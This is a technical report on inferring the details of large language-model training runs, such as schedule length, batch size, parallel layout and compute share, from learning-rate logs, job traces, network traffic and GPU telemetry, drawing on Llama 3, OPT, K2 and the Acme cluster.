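where η_max is the maximum rate and D is the planned number of tokens. With η_max at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, the plan gives 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ after 50 billion tokens and 0.84 × 10⁻⁴ after 100 billion. An outsider with only those two readings can draw a line through them. Extended backwards, it gives the maximum of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and extended forwards, it reaches a tenth of that at 300 billion tokens. Allowing for the warmup changes the result by well under 1%.

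The calculation assumes that the outsider knows the learning rate will stop falling at 10%. Assuming that it would fall to zero would give 333 billion tokens, which is 11% too high. Either way, the outsider would know after 100 billion tokens that the run was about a third complete, and could triple the compute used so far to forecast the total.

A manual cut to the maximum learning rate between the two readings would make the estimate wrong. Suppose the maximum was 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ at the first reading, after 100 billion tokens, and the team cut it to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ before the second, at 120 billion. The learning rate would fall from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.84 × 10⁻⁵, and a line through the two readings would reach zero at 151 billion tokens, about half the planned total. A third reading would reveal the error, because the three points would not lie on a straight line.

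Meta's schedule for Llama 3 405B followed a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula as

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W)))

where t is the current step, W is the number of warmup steps and T is the planned total. Meta used a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵, a minimum of 8 × 10⁻⁷, 8,000 warmup steps and a total of 1.2 million steps. If the peak, the minimum and the warmup are known, one later reading is enough to solve for T.

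The accuracy of the estimate depends on when the outsider takes the reading. At step 100,000 the rate would have been 7.88 × 10⁻⁵, barely below the peak. Rounded to 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, it is consistent with a total run length of 1.05 million to 1.82 million steps. A reading at step 600,000, also rounded to two digits, narrows the range to 1.19 million to 1.21 million. Logs often print more digits, which would make an early reading much more useful.

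An outsider also needs the batch sizes to convert steps to tokens. Meta started Llama 3 with batches of 4 million tokens, because small batches make early training more stable, and later doubled them twice for efficiency. Meta reports that the first doubling came after 252 million tokens, but that would be only 63 steps, well inside the warmup, so it probably meant 252 billion. The second came after 2.87 trillion tokens.

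| Batch size | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 63,000 | 0.25 trillion |
| 8 million | 327,000 | 2.62 trillion |
| 16 million | 810,000 | 12.96 trillion |
| Total | 1.2 million | 15.8 trillion |

The result is about 1% above the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta reports. If "4 million" means 4,194,304, and the larger batch sizes are scaled the same way, the total becomes 16.8 trillion, about 7% too high. Taking the 252 million literally would add another half a trillion. An outsider who misses the batch changes would make a much larger error. Assuming a batch size of 16 million tokens throughout gives 19.2 trillion, and assuming 4 million gives 4.8 trillion, less than a third of the real figure.

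### Schedules that hide the end point

Linear and cosine schedules require the developer to choose the length of the run in advance. Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls the emerging standard. The rate rises during warmup, stays constant for most of the run, and falls quickly at the end. *Power Scheduler* (2024) gives the formula, with n for the current step and N for the total:

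- η × n/N_warmup during the warmup
- η during the stable phase
- η × f(n, N, N_decay) during the last N_decay steps

N appears only in the last line. Until the decay begins, a run planned for 5 trillion tokens and one planned for 50 trillion can have the same learning rates, so no number of readings can distinguish them. The developer may not know the length either. *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on training small models, uses this kind of schedule because a team can continue from a stable-phase checkpoint with more data before the final decay.

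Once the learning rate starts to decay, an outsider can estimate the run's total number of steps. The decay usually takes up the last 10 to 20% of the steps, so a run that starts decaying at step 800,000 should end between about 890,000 and 1 million. IMU-1's experiments suggest a reason to choose the longer end of that range. The final training loss was 3.125 with 20% decay, the same as with a cosine schedule, compared with 3.234 with 10% decay and 3.172 with 30%. But the loss with no decay was 3.188, which is better than with 10% decay. That is odd and suggests that some of the differences may be noise.

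Narrowing the estimate further requires knowing the shape of the decay. Suppose the rate has dropped by 10% after 1,000 steps of decay. If the decay is linear, it will take 10,000 steps in total. IMU-1 used a curve that falls steeply at first, with the rate proportional to 1 minus the square root of the fraction of the decay completed. On that curve, a 10% drop means the decay is only 1% complete and will take 100,000 steps in total.

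*WSM* (2025) goes further and replaces the decay with merging several checkpoints, as the Ling team did. The learning rate would then stay flat until training stopped, so an outsider could learn the run's length only from the end of the log.

### Changes of stage

Llama 3's pretraining had three stages, and each left different traces. After the main stage, Meta lengthened the sequences in six increments, from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. The batch stayed at 16 million tokens, but each token now needed far more attention computation. On the same 16,384 GPUs, a training step at the longest length should have taken roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as before, depending on how one counts attention. An outsider could therefore date the change from the time per step alone.

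In the final stage, called annealing, Meta reduced the learning rate linearly to zero, increased the share of its best data and averaged several checkpoints to make the final model. Meta says this stage covered 40 million tokens, but that would be fewer than three steps. Forty billion, or about 2,500 steps, seems much more likely. A runtime log would settle both this figure and the earlier 252 million. Without one, the published recipe is a less reliable check on what people infer from other records.

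LLM360's K2 has an even clearer boundary between stages. Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ over 1.4 trillion tokens. For the second stage, they warmed it back up to 10⁻⁴, then lowered it to zero over 69.3 billion tokens. The almost sevenfold jump near the end of the run marks the point where they also lengthened the sequences from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 and raised the share of mathematics in the data from 1% to 40% and of code from about 10% to 30%.

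The learning rate doesn't show these percentages. A sudden shift in the loss at a stage boundary would suggest new data, because the loss depends on how predictable the text is, but it wouldn't identify the data. Stages can also appear as separate entries in compute accounts. DeepSeek-V3 went through two rounds of training on longer sequences, up to 32,000 tokens and then 128,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 119,000 GPU-hours for the two rounds together, about 4% of the figure for the main stage.

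Some shifts in a training log come from changes in how the loss is calculated. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) includes a loss curve for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters. The curve has four markers, three for increases in batch size and one for the point when the program stopped counting certain tokens towards the loss. Without the markers, a reader could mistake the effect of excluding those tokens for a change in how well the model was learning.

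*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a measure of how evenly a model used its experts shifted after the team moved to another cluster. The measure shifted because the program had added up the numbers differently, which had no material effect on training quality.

### Loss spikes and their remedies

Unlike with OPT, Meta saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to stop the loss from diverging. DeepSeek reports no rollbacks for V3, and Step 3.5 Flash had one isolated spike before its final decay. The log of a run like these would still show an outsider the planned schedule. It would contain no emergency changes to learn from, but their absence would suggest that the team had a stable recipe.

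Other recent runs have been less calm, even if their final loss curves look smooth. *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), on later models in the K2 line, count spikes on the parts of a run that the team abandoned as well as on the parts it kept. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters. Its two phases of training had these totals:

| Phase | Spikes in the steps kept | Spikes in the steps discarded |
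|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 184 |
| 2 | 71 | 38 |

Of the 376 spikes, 59% are missing from the history of the final model. A developer could honestly publish the loss curve of only the kept steps and still leave out more than half of the spikes. The run is also hard to compare with Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, because "few spikes" depends on what each team counts. K2-V2 flags any point where the loss exceeds its recent level by more than about five times the usual fluctuation. Most of its spikes came in the first 40% of training.

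Most spikes do little harm. One in K2-Horizon lasted a single step, with a loss of 1.07 instead of 0.89, and training continued unaffected. During a more severe spike, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It still hadn't returned to normal when the team discarded that branch, more than 400 steps after the spike began.

Liu and colleagues call the two kinds benign and malignant, and suggest that gradient clipping explains the difference. A spike usually comes with a very large gradient, which clipping scales down, so the damage to the weights is small. If a spike lasts more than 100 steps, some of the gradients are small enough to escape clipping, and the model makes many unclipped updates while it is in a bad state.

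The simplest remedy is to wait. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes two models, trained on text and biological data, that had several short spikes. The team compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on unseen text and found no meaningful damage. The run was fairly short, at about 36,000 steps, and built on existing models, so the result may not apply to a run like OPT's.

If waiting doesn't work, a team can roll back and change something. When training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, Google went back to a point before each spike and skipped a few batches, according to Teague's notes on another talk at the workshop. OPT's engineers lowered the learning rate. K2-Horizon's software restarts from a checkpoint automatically when it detects a spike, and K2-V2 had a preset threshold for rolling back. A fixed rule makes a log easier to interpret because an outsider who knows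 the rule can tell why each rollback happened.

Some loss spikes reveal details of the training data. The Mellum2 team traced two early spikes to text with very little variety, such as one token repeated thousands of times, and then removed every sample with fewer than 82 different tokens. The loss curve also has 16 regular downward spikes in each phase, because each of the phase's 16 files had duplicate documents next to each other at about the same place. From these dips alone, an outsider could count the files and guess that the team hadn't fully removed duplicates.

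### Whether a change caused the improvement

Zhang and colleagues found that OPT's training recovered when they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and that these changes had clear effects on the model's performance on held-out text. Because each recovery involved both changes, and sometimes others, it is hard to credit the lower rate alone. In run 12.42, the team changed the optimiser and the learning rate at once. At some stage they also moved to a newer version of Megatron, which improved stability too.

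The better results on held-out text are weak evidence as well. Lowering the learning rate generally reduces the loss for a while even in a healthy run, which is why schedules end with a decay. An immediate improvement doesn't show that the cut prevented a later divergence or led to a better final model.

K2-Horizon's records show how easily a team could give a remedy too much credit. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from step 199,500 didn't help, but after a rollback to step 196,000 the run passed the same point without a spike. It also passed without a spike on four later restarts from step 199,500, presumably using a new checkpoint saved during the rerun. Soon afterwards the run got stuck again, near step 200,520. The software restarted it from step 200,500 more than forty times, and it got through only after a rollback to step 200,000.

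The deeper rollback, to step 196,000, was apparently enough without a learning-rate cut. If the engineers had also cut the learning rate, the log would have looked like strong evidence that the cut worked.

BigScience had a similar problem with a 104-billion-parameter trial model it trained before BLOOM. Its engineers halved the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, which seemed to help until a huge spike at step 11,500. The model took about 2,000 steps to recover. Changing the random seed, which sets the order of the data among other things, usually moved the problem to another point in the run.

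Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* lists data, modelling choices and numerical problems as possible causes of instability, and the log of one run is rarely enough to tell them apart. A written logbook can also record why the engineers made a change, but their reason is only a best guess about what was wrong.

Separating the causes takes several runs that differ in only one setting. The *rig training logs*, an open collection of 342 small runs, include such runs for learning rate and batch size, with the loss and learning rate at every step. They also include repeated runs with different random seeds, so a reader can check whether a difference is larger than random variation. However, the models in these comparisons have 60 million to 500 million parameters, and several of OPT's problems were hard to reproduce in small models.

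The OPT team could have tested a learning-rate cut by restarting twice from the same checkpoint, once with the old rate and once with the new one. At full speed, 1,000 extra steps would have taken nearly six hours and cost about $14,000 at the logbook's price. Given how K2-Horizon behaved, one pair of runs might not have been enough, and the engineers had a year-end deadline.

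## How the model was divided among GPUs

A training program requires instructions for dividing a model among GPUs before it can load the model, so the parallel layout appears in the job's configuration and usually near the top of its runtime log. The layout is only three or four small numbers, but they can help an outsider work out the batch size, when training switched to long texts, and a rough upper limit on the model's size.

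### One model on 16,384 GPUs

According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes of GPU memory during training, 14 for what a full checkpoint stores and 2 for the gradient. Llama 3 405B would therefore need 6.5 TB, enough to fill 81 H100s, before storing any intermediate results.

In its main configuration, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs, in 16 servers of eight. Each server held one pipeline stage, or about eight of the model's layers. Meta assigned layers to the servers in turn, so the text cycled through the servers several times to pass through the whole model. Within each server, tensor parallelism split every weight matrix into eight pieces, one per GPU. Data parallelism ran 128 copies of the model at once, each on different text.

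This arrangement keeps the heaviest communication on the shortest links. GPUs that share a table of weights have to combine their results in every layer, so they sit in the same server. Neighbouring stages only pass on a layer's output. The 128 copies of the model combine their gradients once per step, so they can be further apart.

A server at the end of the row is idle until text reaches it. To reduce this idle time, called the pipeline bubble, the program splits each copy's share of the batch into microbatches and sends them down the row one after another.

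Context parallelism adds servers to each stage and splits each text among them. For its longest texts, Meta used 16 servers per stage instead of one, each handling a sixteenth of the text. Attention takes more work for later tokens because more tokens come before them. To balance the load, Meta cut each text into 32 chunks and gave each server an early chunk and a late one.

### Llama 3's configuration table

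Meta published three configurations for the run:

| GPUs | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Sequence length | Sequences per copy | TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 32 | 430 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 16 | 400 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 16 | 380 |

Two rules connect the columns:

GPUs = tensor × context × pipeline × data

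tokens per batch = data × sequences per copy × sequence length

On the first line, 8 × 1 × 16 × 64 gives 8,192 GPUs, and 64 copies of 32 sequences of 8,192 tokens give a batch of 16,777,216 tokens. The second line has twice as many copies, each with half as many sequences, so the batch size stays the same. On the last line, 8 × 16 × 16 × 8 gives 16,384 GPUs, and 8 copies of 16 sequences of 131,072 tokens give the same batch size.

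So Meta's "16 million" batch size means 16,777,216 tokens, which the learning-rate schedule alone could not show. At that size, the planned 1.2 million steps come to more than the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta reports, even allowing for the smaller batches early in the run, so Meta may have stopped before the end of its schedule. The table doesn't cover the whole run because it gives no layout for those smaller batches.

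The layout also explains most of the drop in speed from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s. Meta's formula for the pipeline bubble is

idle time / working time = (P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of stages, M is the number of microbatches and V is the number of separate blocks into which each stage's layers are divided. Meta took one layer out of the first stage and one out of the last, and says this left a block in each with no ordinary layers at all. Each block must therefore have been a single layer, so V is 8. The model's depth follows too: 16 stages of eight layers, minus two, is 126, which is correct.

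If each microbatch is one sequence, the idle time is 15/(8 × 32), or 6%, of the working time on 8,192 GPUs and 12% on 16,384. This increase alone would lower the speed by about 5%, and the actual drop was 7%. An inspector who knew the layout could use the same calculation to test a developer's claim that its software was slow, but only for the slowness caused by the pipeline.

### Long texts and model size

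When Meta moved to sequences of 131,072 tokens, context parallelism rose from 1 to 16 and data parallelism fell from 128 to 8. One copy of the model then took up 2,048 GPUs instead of 128. The GPU count and batch size stayed the same, so the only sign of the change in a scheduler's table would be a restart, but a reader could identify the new stage from the layout.

An outsider who knew the old sequence length, 8,192 tokens, and saw context parallelism go to 16 could multiply the two to estimate the new length, 131,072. This works because each server still handled as many tokens of a sequence as before. The estimate relies on a guess about how the engineers used their memory, and a team that was short of memory might use context parallelism on shorter texts. The table also shows only the last of Meta's six increases in length.

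The number of GPUs that hold one copy of a model puts a rough ceiling on its number of parameters. Each copy of Llama 3 was spread over 128 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which could hold at most 640 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, and the model has 405 billion. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a 123-billion-parameter model with eight-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages, or 32 GPUs per copy, which gives a ceiling of 160 billion. However, the ceiling holds only if every copy stores its own optimiser state. Meta divided that state among the copies, so its 128 GPUs could have held a considerably larger model. File sizes are a much better guide to the number of parameters.

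### When the layout is not written down

*The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, notes that published accounts often omit the parallel layout or report it inconsistently. Readers may then know only the GPU count.

The product rule itself is reliable. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, lists six published layouts, and all six multiply out exactly:

| Model | GPUs | Layout |
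|---|---|---|
| Megatron 1T | 3,072 | 8 tensor × 64 pipeline × 6 data |
| MegaScale 175B | 12,288 | 8 tensor × 8 pipeline × 192 data |
| GLM-130B | 768 | 4 tensor × 8 pipeline × 24 data |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 8 tensor × 16 pipeline × 128 data |
| Skywork-MoE | 1,536 | 12 pipeline × 4 expert-data × 32 data |
| MegaScale-MoE | 1,440 | 15 pipeline × 8 expert × 12 data |

The last two are mixtures of experts. Expert parallelism, which MegaScale-MoE used, places different experts on different GPUs.

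Working backwards from the GPU count is harder, because there are 680 ways to write 16,384 as a product of four numbers in order. If tensor parallelism fills an eight-GPU server and there is no context parallelism, only 12 combinations of pipeline and data parallelism remain. A model with 126 layers can't have more than 126 pipeline stages, which rules out five of those. The remaining seven range from one stage and 2,048 copies of the model to 64 stages and 32 copies, so the GPU count alone still isn't enough to determine how the model was divided.

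An outsider can learn more from changes in the GPU count. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) explains that a model with eight pipeline stages and four tensor pieces needs 32 GPUs for one copy, so the job can grow only in multiples of 32. If a job trace showed the same model running on 480, 448 and 416 GPUs at different times, an outsider could guess that one copy took 32 GPUs, or some number that divides 32.

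### Activity counters and the sampling interval

GPU activity rises and falls within each training step, in a pattern that depends on how the model is divided. The Shanghai AI Laboratory showed this by profiling its 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, taking a reading every millisecond. It compared two ways of dividing the model at the same batch size.

The older version of the training software used eight-way tensor parallelism and a four-stage pipeline, which left room for 64 copies of the model. The newer version used hierarchical ZeRO, which splits the stored weights, gradients and optimiser state among GPUs in groups of up to 64. Each GPU fetches the pieces it needs, so there is no pipeline to fill and drain. The activity counters recorded higher peaks and shorter idle periods with the newer version, which trained about 16% faster.

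An outsider could therefore have used the counters to tell the two methods apart. The counters would have been less useful for measuring compute, because the newer version also recomputed activations, and the counters don't distinguish repeated work from new work. The 16% figure may not apply to other clusters, since the best layout depends on the network.

The laboratory's routine monitoring took a reading every 15 seconds, which is too infrequent for this kind of analysis on many runs. A Llama 3 training step needs about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, based on six operations per parameter per token, with 405 billion parameters and 16.8 million tokens. At 400 TFLOP/s each, 16,384 GPUs can do 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so a step lasts about 6.2 seconds. By the same arithmetic, a GPU spends only about 15 milliseconds on one sequence's forward pass through one layer and 30 milliseconds on the backward pass.

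When readings are 15 seconds apart, more than two steps pass between them. If the monitor averages over each interval, the cycle almost disappears. If it takes instantaneous readings, they fall at a different point in the step each time and produce a false cycle of about 36 seconds, which an outsider could mistake for the length of a step.

Slower steps are easier to see in monitoring data. BLOOM's steps took about 108 seconds, so monitoring every 15 seconds would have sampled each one about seven times, which is enough to time the steps but not to follow single microbatches.

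Even slow sampling may preserve some evidence of the layout. In the Shanghai profiles, GPUs in different pipeline stages used different amounts of memory, because each stage has to keep the intermediate results of a different number of unfinished microbatches. Training software tends to keep memory once it has reserved it, so these differences could show up in ordinary memory readings. An outsider could then sort the GPUs by memory use and perhaps count the stages.

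### Traces of single operations

ByteDance records the layout much more directly. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,079 ByteDance pretraining jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. Those jobs used about half of the GPU-hours that ByteDance devoted to training language models in that period. A straggler is a worker that takes longer than its peers and makes them wait.

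ByteDance's profiling tool covers 10% of training steps by default. For each forward or backward computation and each exchange of data between pipeline stages or copies of the model, it logs the start and end times, the step, the microbatch, the stage and the copy. An outsider could use these labels to work out the degrees of pipeline and data parallelism and the number of microbatches.

The log doesn't label tensor or context parallelism, but the product rule gives the two multiplied together. For Llama 3's main configuration, 16,384 GPUs divided by 16 pipeline stages and 128 model copies is 8, which could come from either kind of parallelism. For the long-text configuration, the result is 128. Tensor parallelism rarely extends beyond one server of eight GPUs, so context parallelism would have to be about 16.

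The timings also give clues to the vocabulary size and the model's width. Besides running its layers, the last pipeline stage has to turn the model's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a test with nine layers per stage, Lin and colleagues found that this scoring took over nine times as long as an ordinary layer, and the last stage's forward computation took 2.07 times as long as an average stage's. The ratio grows with the vocabulary and shrinks as the model gets wider.

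Uneven microbatch times suggest that the training data included long texts. Attention computation grows with the square of the sequence length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each. A microbatch slowed by long texts is slow in both the forward and backward passes. Lin and colleagues treated a correlation of at least 0.9 between forward and backward times as a sign of uneven lengths and found it in 21.4% of jobs. They based the threshold on experience with their own jobs, so it might not work as well elsewhere.

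A small sample of steps would give an inspector a good estimate of a job's speed, as long as the developer couldn't choose the steps. In jobs that stragglers slowed by more than 10%, the typical step was slowed about as much as the whole job, and even at the 90th percentile the slowdown was only 6% greater. A small sample could still miss a short stage or a brief change of layout.

### Inferring the layout from network traffic

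A cloud company that rents out GPUs usually can't see its customers' code, but it can see their network traffic. Most of the traffic between servers comes from data parallelism. Tensor parallelism produces more traffic, but it stays inside the server, according to *MonkeyTree* (2026). On the data-centre network, data-parallel traffic was 7.5 times as large as pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times as large for a GPT model.

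Data-parallel traffic is proportional to model size. In Llama 3's main configuration, each GPU held about 3.2 billion parameters. If it sent 4 bytes per parameter to combine gradients and 2 to share the updated weights, it would send about 19 GB per step. An outsider who measured this traffic could divide it by 6 bytes and multiply by the 128 GPUs that held each copy of the model to get about 405 billion parameters. Someone who assumed a total of 4 bytes per parameter would overestimate the model's size by 50%.

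Borzyk, in a thesis at Heidelberg University, compared measured traffic with the predictions of this kind of formula. The agreement was excellent for data parallelism, but the predictions for tensor and expert parallelism were consistently too low because they left out the overhead of frequent synchronisation and of routing tokens to experts. An outsider who used the tensor and expert formulas to infer a model's size from its traffic would therefore tend to overestimate it.

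Alibaba Cloud already infers layouts from traffic in order to find network faults. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SkeletonHunter*, describe a system that reads the throughput of each network card once a second and doesn't inspect the customer's code. It works in four steps:

1. It converts each card's throughput into a set of frequencies, which describes the rhythm of its bursts.
2. It groups cards with similar rhythms, since GPUs in the same position in different copies do the same work at the same time. The groups should be about equal in size, the size must divide the total number of cards, and no group may contain two cards from one server.
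3. It takes the group size as the data parallelism and divides the number of GPUs by it to get tensor × pipeline.
4. It uses small delays between bursts to put the pipeline stages in order, because earlier stages start first.

For a job on 512 GPUs with eight-way tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, step 2 should produce 64 groups of eight GPUs. The group size gives a data parallelism of 8, so the product of tensor and pipeline parallelism is 512 / 8 = 64. If tensor parallelism uses all eight GPUs in a server, the pipeline has eight stages.

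Liu and colleagues don't report how often the inferred layout is right. They do report 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall for detecting network failures. This is some indirect evidence that the layout is accurate, because the system tests only the connections that the layout shows as in use, and a badly wrong layout should cause it to miss failures. But the engineers learned of missed failures from customers' complaints, so the true recall may be lower.

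The method also had favourable conditions. The operator knew which GPUs belonged to each job, and nearly every GPU had its own network card. A training step typically lasted about 30 seconds, so taking a reading every second gave about 30 readings per step. Llama 3 would have given six readings per step, and its neighbouring stages would have been only tens of milliseconds apart, so the readings might have shown the number of copies of the model but probably not the order of the stages. Liu and colleagues expect the method to extend to expert parallelism, but they warn that it can fail on new kinds of parallelism and on jobs that customers start only for debugging.

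Readings from network switches are harder to use than readings from each server's cards. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a Japanese AI cluster, found that the cluster's switch counters combined the traffic of every job in the same part of the network. Another job on six servers inflated the totals for one measured job. A second measured job ran across both halves of the cluster, but counters were available for only one half. The cluster's regular telemetry came once a minute, which smoothed away the short bursts that Alibaba's method depends on.

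## How a whole cluster's job records divide the compute budget

A cluster runs many jobs besides the one that produces a finished model. The scheduler's table lists all of them, so an outsider who knows what each job was for can add up the GPU time spent on each purpose. The most useful public data come from Acme, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's data centre, because the researchers who published its trace also sorted the jobs by purpose.

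### Acme's job mix

Roughly 410,000 of the 1.09 million jobs in the 2023 trace used no GPU. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* gives these figures for Acme's two clusters, Seren and Kalos:

| | Seren | Kalos |
|---|---|---|
| A100 GPUs | 2,288 | 2,416 |
| Jobs using GPUs | 664,000 | 20,000 |
| Average GPUs per job | 5.7 | 26.8 |
| Pretraining, share of jobs | 0.9% | 3.2% |
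| Pretraining, share of GPU time | 69.5% | 94.0% |

In Kalos, evaluations, which test a model on sets of benchmark questions, made up 92.9% of the jobs but only 0.8% of the GPU time. The average pretraining job used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation.

Pretraining had a smaller share in Seren, which also handled fine-tuning and work on models that process both images and text. If the two clusters were equally busy, pretraining took about 82% of their combined GPU time. The trace leaves out the computers that served finished models to users, as well as Acme's clusters for fields such as autonomous driving, so these are shares of language-model development only.

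The share of GPU time is more reliable than the share of jobs. For its failure analysis, the paper counts 32,500 tasks in Kalos, including 647 for pretraining. Those 647 equal 3.2% of the 20,000 GPU jobs but 2.0% of the tasks. The paper doesn't explain why there were more tasks than jobs, though perhaps some jobs ran several evaluations. Counting them differently would hardly change the shares of GPU time, because a few large jobs used almost all of it.

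Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used over 96% of the GPU time in Kalos. Someone who knew only the jobs' sizes could have counted all of these as pretraining and come close to pretraining's actual share of GPU time. At least two percentage points would have been other work. This may have been debugging, since debugging jobs ranged from a few GPUs to a great many.

The trace also gives an upper limit on the compute. If every GPU in Kalos had been busy for all 184 days, they would have used 10.7 million GPU-hours. Pretraining's 94% share of that would be 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% utilisation. So even a single model trained with all of Kalos's pretraining compute would probably have stayed well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

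### Earlier clusters

The public traces from before large language models cover many kinds of machine learning, and their jobs used fewer GPUs on average than Acme's. The average job used 1.9 GPUs in Microsoft's Philly (2017), 3.7 in SenseTime's Helios (2020) and 0.7 in Alibaba's PAI (2020), compared with 6.3 in Acme. PAI, which also served models to users, let several jobs share a GPU, so its average could fall below one.

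Most jobs in all four data centres used a single GPU. These jobs took over 68% of the GPU time in PAI but less than 2% in Acme. An inspector estimating total compute could safely ignore them in Acme, but would miss most of the compute by ignoring them in PAI.

Jobs also became shorter. The average Philly job ran 12.8 times as long as the average Acme job, and the median job in both Acme clusters lasted two minutes. The paper suggests four reasons: faster hardware, more GPUs per job, many small evaluations, and frequent failures.

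### Completed, failed and cancelled jobs

About 40% of Acme's jobs failed, mostly early, and these used around 10% of the GPU time. Users cancelled only about 7% of jobs, but those jobs took more than 60% of the GPU time. Completed jobs took 20 to 30%. An outsider who counted only the completed jobs, assuming the others had produced nothing, would therefore miss most of the compute.

*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that completed jobs used about 20 to 50% of GPU resources across Philly, Helios and Acme. Heavy GPU use by jobs that don't complete therefore isn't limited to one laboratory.

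A cancelled job is often a successful part of a longer run. If engineers stop pretraining to change a setting after a loss spike, the scheduler records a cancellation, and the next job continues from a checkpoint. Users also cancelled jobs that had frozen without printing an error. Those jobs did waste GPU time, but they have the same status in the records.

Fewer than 5% of Acme's pretraining jobs lasted more than a day, so a run of several weeks takes up many rows. To measure it, an outsider would have to join those rows, for example by matching jobs that have the same working directory and GPU count and start soon after one another. This method is guesswork when a team trains two similar models at once, and it fails if the team changes both the GPU count and the working directory partway through a run.

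### Evaluation bursts and trial runs

The Shanghai team regularly tested checkpoints during pretraining, each on around 60 datasets. It usually submitted these evaluations together at low priority, and they waited longer for GPUs than any other type of job. An outsider could use the pattern of these jobs to reconstruct training runs, though the paper doesn't do so.

Many small jobs submitted at the same moment probably mean that a new checkpoint was ready to evaluate. If each job handles one dataset, the number of jobs is the number of datasets in the evaluation suite. It is better to group the jobs by submission time than by start time, because a full cluster may start them hours apart.

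About 18,600 of the 20,000 jobs in Kalos (92.9%) were evaluations. At 60 evaluations per checkpoint, that makes 310 checkpoints in six months, or 1.7 a day. The laboratory's recovery system could save a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so the laboratory probably evaluated only the checkpoints it thought worth evaluating. Some evaluations may also have run in Seren, regardless of which cluster had trained the model.

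Retries would also slightly inflate the count for any one burst. About 6.7% of evaluation tasks in Kalos hit errors, so a suite of 60 datasets would produce about 64 jobs if the team resubmitted each failed task once. If the team evaluated other developers' models for comparison, those jobs would look like evaluations of new checkpoints.

The laboratory then built a system that would make this inference much harder. It combines small datasets into one job, splits large ones, and moves the scoring of answers to separate jobs that need no GPU. It also starts a job on each available server just to load the model. The number of GPU jobs would therefore depend on the number of free servers as well as the number of datasets. In a test with 63 datasets, the system cut the total time by a factor of 1.3 on one server and 1.8 on four.

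Medium-sized jobs may be trial runs for a larger model. Developers often train small models to choose their data and settings, as Meta did before Llama 3 and Hugging Face before SmolLM3. In a job trace, this might appear as a series of jobs with the same GPU count and similar running times, followed by a much larger job. But the Shanghai laboratory also trained 7-billion-parameter models as products, so a reader couldn't tell from a job trace alone which runs were trials.

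The paper counts both trial runs and final runs as pretraining, so its 94% figure for pretraining is not the share that went into finished models.

### What job names add

The researchers sorted Acme's jobs by the division that submitted them and by metadata such as job names. Although they had inside knowledge of both, they left some jobs unclassified. An outsider with the same table, minus the names, would have only each job's size, timing, priority and status.

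Job names are also easy to change. A team can call a pretraining job an evaluation, or use code names that nobody else understands, without changing what the GPUs do.

Wang and colleagues built a tool that doesn't depend on names. A language model starts from a job's working directory and launch command, searches the source code, and fills in a form that must include the model's name, the type of task, the number of training steps and the dataset. Their sample entry describes a 12-layer GPT model trained on the Pile for 80,000 steps, with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001.

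The tool was built to help schedulers predict how long jobs will take, but an inspector could use the same information to sort jobs by purpose. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft, SenseTime and the Shanghai laboratory all have the complete source code and logs for every job on their clusters. However, the completed form contains a good part of the recipe. A developer could run the tool on its own machines and release only each job's category, but the inspector would then need some way to check the categories.

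### Classifying jobs from telemetry

GPU sensor readings may be enough to identify the type of neural network a job is training, without reading its code. Tang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), using 3,430 training jobs from a university cluster. They had labelled each job by hand as one of 26 types of network, most of them for images. Each sample was about a minute of readings from seven GPU sensors, including activity, memory, temperature and power.

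The best classifier identified the type of network 93% of the time from the middle minute of a job and 83% from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading data. The most accurate method reduced each sample to 28 numbers that describe how the sensor readings vary, separately and together.

The 93% is probably too optimistic for new jobs. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced over 17,000 series of readings. The paper doesn't say whether readings from the same job could appear in both the training set and the test set. If they did, the classifier could have done well partly by recognising jobs it had already seen. It also only had to choose among 26 known networks, and a real cluster would contain unfamiliar ones.

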